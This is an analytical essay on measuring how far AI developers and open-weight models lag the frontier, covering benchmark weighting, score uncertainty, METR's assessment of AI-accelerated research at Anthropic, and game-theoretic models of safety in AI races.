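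In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured the lag in cybersecurity, putting it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other is a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The best-known of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

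Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for open models in cybersecurity. It also lists a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning using 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

| Evaluator | Model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
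| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

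All of these compare Chinese or open-weight models with the closed frontier. When the closed model being matched is known, the lag also shows how far one developer is behind another. For example, GLM-5.2's four-month lag in cybersecurity puts Z.ai four months behind Anthropic in that area.

AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months, though both are for the same field. A model can have the skills for each step of an attack but be unable to follow a long plan. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also says its results probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

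Evaluators also disagree on whether followers are unusually weak in cybersecurity. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, but Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in cybersecurity than its four-month average for open models in general. The two used different models and dates, and timing may explain part of the disagreement. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

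A model can lead in one field and trail well behind in another, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that on its release in July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, in tests by Arena, the company behind the LMArena rankings. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the software, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In another test, The Last Ones, it reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

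The two institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models because it rests on this one set of 41 tasks. Even so, an analyst would have put Moonshot ahead of Anthropic by looking only at web design, and far behind by looking only at hacking.

### Choosing and weighting the tests

When developers have different strengths, the weight of each test can decide which one comes first. CAISI's July data include two programming benchmarks on which Anthropic and OpenAI swap places:

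| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Average with equal weights | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| Average with 80% of the weight on SWE-Bench Verified | 81.8% | 80.4% |

OpenAI is ahead on the equally weighted average and Anthropic on the unequally weighted one. Neither set of weights is correct in general. A company that mainly fixes bugs in existing software may reasonably care more about SWE-Bench Verified than about PortBench, which measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another language.

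Equal weighting is also a choice, because the analyst decides what counts as one item. Three of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's May evaluation were mathematics tests on which every model scored at least 90 percent. Weighting each benchmark equally would have given mathematics a third of the total weight. CAISI instead weighted its five fields equally, which gave mathematics a fifth.

Different companies' models have different strengths, so the choice of benchmarks in an index affects comparisons at the top. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models' results on SWE-Bench Verified (programming) and GPQA Diamond (science), using mostly developer-reported scores. For a given programming score, Google's models averaged about 12 points higher in science than Anthropic's, so adding more science to an index would tend to help Google. However, these averages are based on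 few models, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, were more than 16 points apart by the same measure.

Amin also found that the five best programming models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but differed by up to 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. How close the models appeared therefore depended on which benchmark was used.

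One number can still be a reasonable summary if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this using Artificial Analysis scores for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular setting) that had results on all 12 benchmarks studied. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and a single factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation they had in common.

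Much of that factor reflects newer models being better at nearly everything. Release date alone explained half of its variation, and the factor's share fell by about 15 percentage points once Zhu adjusted for date. When Zhu tried to predict each benchmark from the others, using several factors gave better predictions than a single index under the best-fitting statistical methods, though not under all methods. A single index therefore separates this year's models from last year's well, but it leaves out more of what distinguishes two companies' models released in the same month.

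SemiAnalysis chose four benchmarks for each of three eras instead of using a single long-running index. It ran most of the tests itself, serving each open model with software and hardware from the time of its release. It then rescaled the four scores and weighted them equally in a composite. The current set covers programming, web research and customer-service work at a bank, but no mathematics or science. Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on this set, though SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

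The measured lag between two developers can depend on which tests are used. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. By the thresholds in *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek caught up 4.3 months later, when it released R1. On SemiAnalysis's composite, R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version of R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

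The measured catch-up time also depends on which model is chosen to start an era. SemiAnalysis reports that open models caught up about twice as fast in each new era. For the current era, it uses the 4.8 months Moonshot took to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and no open model passed it for six months. Starting the era with GPT-5.2 instead would noticeably reduce the speed-up since the previous era.

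Models that score highly on many tests are not always widely used. The newsletter Interconnects contrasts the excellent benchmark results of Google's Gemini 3 with its "remarkable irrelevance" where people were deploying agents. An index built mainly from exam-style questions could therefore overstate Google's position in agentic work.

### Gaps stated as percentages

News reports often give the gap between China and the United States as a percentage. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the June figure as 6 percent. By these figures, China seems to have closed most of the gap within a year.

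The gap between two developers' scores on a test capped at 100% shrinks as both approach the top, even if one stays exactly as far behind in time. The ECI formula makes this easy to check for a follower that stays eight ECI points behind the leader, or about seven months at the trend rate, when both take a test with ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21.

| Leader's ECI | Follower's ECI | Leader's expected score | Follower's expected score | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
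|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 142 | 72% | 33% | 55% |
| 160 | 152 | 96% | 80% | 16% |
| 170 | 162 | 99% | 97% | 2% |

The percentage falls from 16 to 2 between the second and third rows, although the lead is still seven months. The frontier gains those ten points in less than nine months. If Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages come from scores with a ceiling, an unchanged lead would produce about the same fall as the one during 2026, from 15 to 3 percent. The gap may still have changed, but the percentages don't establish that it narrowed.

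A percentage gap also depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on the PUMaC mathematics problems, 6 percent behind on GPQA Diamond and 55 percent behind on the hacking challenges. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March, according to China Daily, while Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent two months later. The two organisations use different measures, so the larger figure doesn't show that China fell further behind in the spring.

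### The same model under different conditions

Even when two evaluators give a model the same test, they can get different scores. CAISI and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI, both tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* set the results side by side:

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
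|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 79% | 63% | 16 points |
| ARC Prize | 85% | 69% | 16 points |

CAISI averages the scores of all the tasks, while ARC Prize calculates its official score differently. That may explain why both models scored about six points lower in CAISI's results. Because both scores dropped equally, the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is the same in either source. An analyst who mixed the sources would get a difference of 10 points using CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5 and ARC Prize's for Opus 4.6, or 22 points the other way round.

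Mixing scores from different sources is a particular problem for the threshold method. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 46 percent on the same tasks. If the model would have scored six points higher under ARC Prize's method, it would also have crossed the 50 percent threshold, and the study would have counted the gap as closed instead of open.

The wording of a prompt can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The five models in its July table, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, scored within four points of each other on each of those tests. A tester could have ranked them in almost any order by using a good prompt for one company and a poor one for another.

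Safety filters can also lower a score. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so its hacking scores reflect what Anthropic and OpenAI have built, including abilities that ordinary customers can't use. That is the right comparison for measuring a lead, but few outside testers can get the safeguards switched off.

ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, led to a public dispute over how test conditions affect the ranking of two top companies. In the spring, the test was too hard to distinguish between developers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, and a ratio of more than two to one means little when both models fail almost everything. On 24 July, Anthropic's Opus 5 took the record with 30.2 percent,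 according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI replied that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Opus 5 when testers used OpenAI's latest programming interface and two extra settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet answered that general-purpose settings available to every customer are acceptable, but software built for the benchmark is not. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

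ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the test. One passes on only the notes the model chose to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Using the same harness for every company is fair in one sense, but it can handicap a company whose model works best with a different one. Letting each company use its best setup measures what customers could get, but it also rewards effort spent on the setup.

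### Ranking OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

The three leading companies were close together in Epoch AI's data from May 2026:

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April | 158.2 | 155.4 to 165.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |

The intervals are ten to eleven points wide, and only two points separate the highest score from the lowest. It would be natural to conclude that the data say nothing about the order. But each interval describes the uncertainty about one model's position on the scale, and ranking two models requires the uncertainty about the difference between them:

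variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the errors in the two scores move together. If it is zero, the difference is more uncertain than either score. If most of the error is shared, the shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, as it did for the two models on ARC-AGI-2.

ECI errors are partly shared because all the scores come from one statistical fit. If a resampled dataset makes a hard benchmark look harder, every model that did well on it will tend to move up. This effect appears large in the May data, where GPT-5 has an interval from 146.4 to 157.6 even though it helps to set the scale at 150. The scale itself therefore seems to shift between resampled datasets. OpenAI's o3 has nearly the same score in the May data as in the data behind Epoch AI's later estimate of the frontier trend,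 but its interval is about ten points wide in the May data and only about three points wide in the later data.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which gives a 90 percent interval about ten and a half points wide. The chance that the higher-scoring model is really better then depends on the correlation between the errors:

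| Comparison | Difference in ECI | No correlation | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.7 | 2.0 | 67% | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 64% | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over Opus 4.7 | 0.4 | 54% | 59% | 67% |

The published intervals are identical in all three cases, so readers cannot tell from them which column is right. Epoch AI avoids this problem when matching open models to closed ones by counting how often one model beats the other across the resampled datasets. The same count for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 would be far more useful for ranking OpenAI and Anthropic than the models' separate intervals.

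The May scores suggest at most that OpenAI was probably ahead and that Google and Anthropic were too close to separate. Resampling can show how much the result depends on particular scores in the dataset, but not whether all the tests favour one company's strengths or whether a poor setup lowered another's scores. The September revision of the index widened the score gap between OpenAI and Google, which supports their ranking but shows how uncertain the size of the gap was.

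Measuring the lead in time is also difficult because small differences in score decide which release counts as a match. If Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reached that capability 56 days before Anthropic. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 14 days before Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Epoch AI scored it less than one and a half points lower. If those two models were really equal, Anthropic was ahead by those 14 days. An error of that size in the score gap would therefore change the measured lead by ten weeks and reverse the order of the two companies.

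## Whether leads last, shrink or grow

Even a perfect measurement gives the lead on only one date. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another and both keep improving at the same speed. The leader reaches each new level of capability four months before the follower. It can use that time to sell the better model or to test it, but a year later it is still only four months ahead. If AI speeds up the leader's research but not the follower's, the four-month lead could become much longer.

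### A leader that doubles its speed

In a hypothetical example, two developers have both been gaining 14 ECI points a year, the recent rate of the frontier, and one is four months ahead. The leader then doubles its rate to 28 points a year, while the follower stays at 14.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Score gap in ECI points | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
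| 0 | 4.7 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 9.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 | 14.0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 18.7 | 8 months | 16 months |

For the first four months the backward-looking gap doesn't change, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. After that it grows by half a month each month. The forward-looking gap grows by a full month each month from the start. Most published estimates are backward-looking, so they would show the acceleration late. The score gap would show it at once if the leader released its new models without delay.

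The result changes if the follower gets the same speed-up later. Suppose any developer doubles its speed once its models are good enough to do much of its research, and the leader has just passed that point. The follower passes it four months later and also starts gaining 28 points a year. The leader is then 9.3 points ahead instead of 4.7, but the follower now gains 9.3 points in four months, so the lead is still four months. AI that speeds up its own development increases the capability gap that each month of lead represents. It lengthens the lead in time only if the follower gets a smaller speed-up when it reaches the same level.

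### The gap since 2023

The longest record compares open-weight with closed models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which outscored it, 16 months later. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V2 had already matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. These lags were long partly because the frontier rose only four points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain that takes less than four months at the recent rate. Llama 3.1 405B could therefore outscore a 16-month-old model and also come within weeks of the best closed model.

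Frontier progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in October 2024.

In *How far behind are open models?*, the gap is smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and widens afterwards. On the ECI, the lag similarly grew from 34 days for R1 to about six months for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. But on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier than R1 had been. The evidence that the gap has widened is strongest on private tests and general indexes, and weakest on indexes that give more weight to programming and agentic work.

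In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argued in February that the gap between open and closed models was holding steady at about six months. Every four to six months, a new open-weight model sets off talk of parity, and then the closed developers release something better. Lambert was surprised that the gap was not growing, given how much more Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spend on research and training.

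One explanation Lambert considers is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a developer that keeps eight times as much compute as a rival stays three doublings ahead, so its lead in points neither shrinks nor grows as both budgets increase. Followers also train on the leaders' outputs, although Lambert thinks this helps less now that models learn more from trial and error than from another model's answers.

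### Forecasts of catching up

In July 2026, scaling01 extended the ECI trends of Chinese developers to 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Trend line | Central date for reaching 161 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

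Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has an ECI score of 162, on 23 October. Taken literally, that score means Moonshot reached the target two months early, before the start of the interval for its own trend.

However, the scale had shifted since July. Fable 5 scored 160 in scaling01's article and 162.5 in Epoch AI's September data, and Kimi K3 rose from 155.5 to 157.3. scaling01 had put Mythos Preview one point above Fable 5, which would make it about 163.5 on the September scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162, so by this estimate no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview at the start of November. At its July rate of improvement, Moonshot would take about 40 days to close the gap, which is close to the original forecast. The gap is also well within the uncertainty of the scores. A forecast of when one model will match another is easier to check than a forecast of when it will reach a particular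 score, because revisions tend to change both models' scores.

Forecasts that followers would catch up have done worse. Dborin's predicted date for parity passed with open models still three months behind. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01's trend lines showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models overtaking American ones late that year. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, so Moonshot would have to close that gap in less than three months to meet the February forecast.

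Lambert forecast that open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was at the bottom of that range on the ECI and well below it on the Progress Index.

The leader's score has since risen again. Bogaart and colleagues gave Fable 5.2's score as 174 in November, 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. At its July rate of 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would reach that score in early September 2027. At its faster rate between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 17 points a year, it would do so in early July 2027. The forward-looking gap is therefore about eight to ten months, compared with a backward-looking gap of six months when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Either a recent speed-up by the leader or one unusually strong release would produce this pattern.

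### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that a leading developer has sped up comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

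METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

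The ratio also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. Adding recent internal models made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The future of Anthropic's lead depends heavily on whether its progress jumped once or moved to a faster rate. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the same trend. If Mythos Preview scored higher simply because it was a much larger model, Anthropic gained five months once, and a rival could gain the same by training a larger model. A faster rate of progress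 would add to the lead every month. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a steeper slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. If that is right, part of the doubling is a one-time gain.

### Where Anthropic stood in 2025

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. An example with invented scores shows how this can happen:

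| | October 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 | Second year's gain ÷ first year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 136 | 150 | 177 | 27 ÷ 14 = 1.9 |
| Best model of any developer | 136 | 153 | 177 | 24 ÷ 17 = 1.4 |

The two rows differ only by three points in October 2025. If a rival was ahead of Anthropic then, some of Anthropic's later gain only matched what the rival had already achieved.

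Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its rivals' scores make the 2025 frontier look higher than it was. The public ECI gives some support to the idea that Anthropic was behind, since no Anthropic model matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, until Opus 4.5 in November.

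nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), proposes a third explanation. The frontier's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no change of pace that year. Anthropic's own slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the public ECI shows this without any internal models. Each company therefore doubled its speed once, about a year apart. If AI agents had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

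METR's findings don't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic's higher speed comes mostly from a technique its main rival already has. METR thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of it. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's higher speed gives little reason to expect a growing lead. If METR is right about the 80 percent, the lead depends on how much help OpenAI and Google get from their own models.

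### How much help a doubling requires

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Training compute did not grow faster, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If each normally contributes half, and normal progress counts as 1, the contribution from methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which means better methods must arrive three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they must arrive two and a half times as fast.

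Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for some uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12.

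The square root also limits how much a better model adds to a lead. Suppose the leader's models multiply its researchers' work by ten, and a rival's older models multiply its researchers' work by five. If both have the same compute for experiments, the leader makes discoveries only 1.4 (√2) times as fast, although its researchers get twice as much help.

### What the redactions hide

METR's evidence for the 80 percent figure is not public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them. These data could best distinguish a lasting acceleration from a late catch-up or a larger model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this either.

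Anthropic's earlier public statement gave a slightly different impression from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A difference of a few hundredths matters here because Anthropic's safety policy recognises a dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

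The assessment covers only Anthropic, but the size of a lead also depends on how fast rivals progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, so Anthropic may not be the only developer to have sped up.

### Different speeds at different companies

In July, scaling01 fitted a separate ECI trend to each company. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. If those rates continued, Anthropic would gain 4 to 11 points on OpenAI each year, equal to three to nine months of OpenAI's progress. Z.ai would gain about two points a year on OpenAI. It was almost ten points behind in August, so catching up would take about five years.

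Three months after scaling01's fit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was level with Anthropic's best model. Within weeks, Anthropic set the record of 174. Slopes fitted to a few releases did not predict either event, and they are a poor basis for saying that one company is increasing its lead over the other.

Google DeepMind at first described its own progress very differently from how METR described Anthropic's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company said in October it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

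At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may refer to different periods or define a speed-up differently, but they could also both be true of the same period. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Cotra argues, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising steadily.

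Benchmark gains also may not translate fully into faster research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' ECI scores to estimate the length of task they should complete 80 percent of the time, then compared the estimates with what OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR also says that the connection between its measurements and broader abilities is uncertain. If higher scores add much less to real research than to test results, a leader's advantage from better models will compound more slowly than its benchmark scores suggest.

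### The growing lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose competitors are at least three months behind. The scenario assumes that gaps between companies will widen once the advantage of having the best models starts to compound. OpenBrain's researchers use models that nobody outside the company has, so they build the next model sooner, and that model speeds them up further.

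For this to happen, the leader has to keep its best models or its methods to itself. Companies already do this to some extent by holding back models and blocking requests for help with frontier development. METR's assessment suggests this help can be large. If Anthropic's researchers do about ten times as much work with internal models, even a moderately worse model would slow a rival somewhat.

Critics of the assumption reply that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed close together and that each keeps benefiting from the others' work. Researchers change employers and talk to friends at rival companies, and competitors learn from published results or steal unpublished ones. OpenAI was once the clear leader but no longer is. Anthropic asked METR to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which implies that rivals could copy at least some of what it has learned.

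Suppliers also spread advantages between companies. Google and Anthropic both use Google's TPU chips, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it. A better chip or a better set of training environments from an outside firm can reach several developers at about the same time. Anthropic has also been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. By You's estimates, OpenAI spends more, but its spending has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If those rates continued after Anthropic drew level, Anthropic would move increasingly far ahead.

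Copying can still be slow. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of a method that OpenAI introduced in September 2024. A leader that used its models to speed up its research during such a year could gain far more than OpenAI did, because the 2024 models were too weak to contribute much to their own development.

One of the people behind *AI 2027* has since conceded that the race was closer than the scenario assumed, but still considers a single leader a reasonable guess. This person argues that the companies drew level because OpenAI faltered, which was unusual, and that one company will probably be a couple of months ahead again in a few years. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a lead will keep growing, and ordinary differences in luck and management would be enough to produce a lead of that size.

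The public scores of 2026 fit the weaker claim better, because OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in June but caught up in October. Scores lag behind internal progress, so a recent divergence might not be visible yet. One way to check is to track Anthropic's lead over Google, which was eight points in November. If Anthropic gained 28 points a year and Google 14, the lead would grow to 15 points by May 2027. If it stayed at about eight points, the two companies would have improved at about the same rate.

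## Whether knowing the lead makes a race safer

If Anthropic knows it is pulling ahead of Google, it can spend more time testing each model and still be first. If Google knows too, it might skip some of its own tests to catch up. Better estimates of a lead could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem. The numbers in them are invented, so the models show which assumptions make information dangerous but not how likely a disaster is. The supposed missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a real case in which one side badly misjudged its position.

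### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

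A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety have the same units here. A capability lead (Δ) of 0.2 gives a team as much speed as it would gain by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. If taking every precaution would delay a company by ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months.

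Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by going below s − Δ, since it has to make up for its lower capability by dropping precautions. Its expected payoffs are:

- if it overtakes the leader: just under s − Δ
- if it lets the leader win: s × (1 − e)

Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e. The leader can therefore keep safety of at most

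s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2. It gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing, so it has no reason to cut safety that far. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, for a payoff just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

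A lead of 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution. Enmity matters just as much. If it were 1 instead of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 would allow safety of only 0.2.

### When more information raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. They draw each capability at random from 0 to a maximum, µ. When µ is 1, the largest possible lead is worth as much as dropping every precaution, and when µ is larger, capability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

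| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when neither team knows where it stands. A team in that position gains only a small chance of winning by dropping a precaution, and doing so makes its own AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to this position in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's companies can test their own models, so the last two columns apply to them. Publishing both capabilities lowers the danger in the first row, raises it in the second and fourth, and makes no difference in the third.

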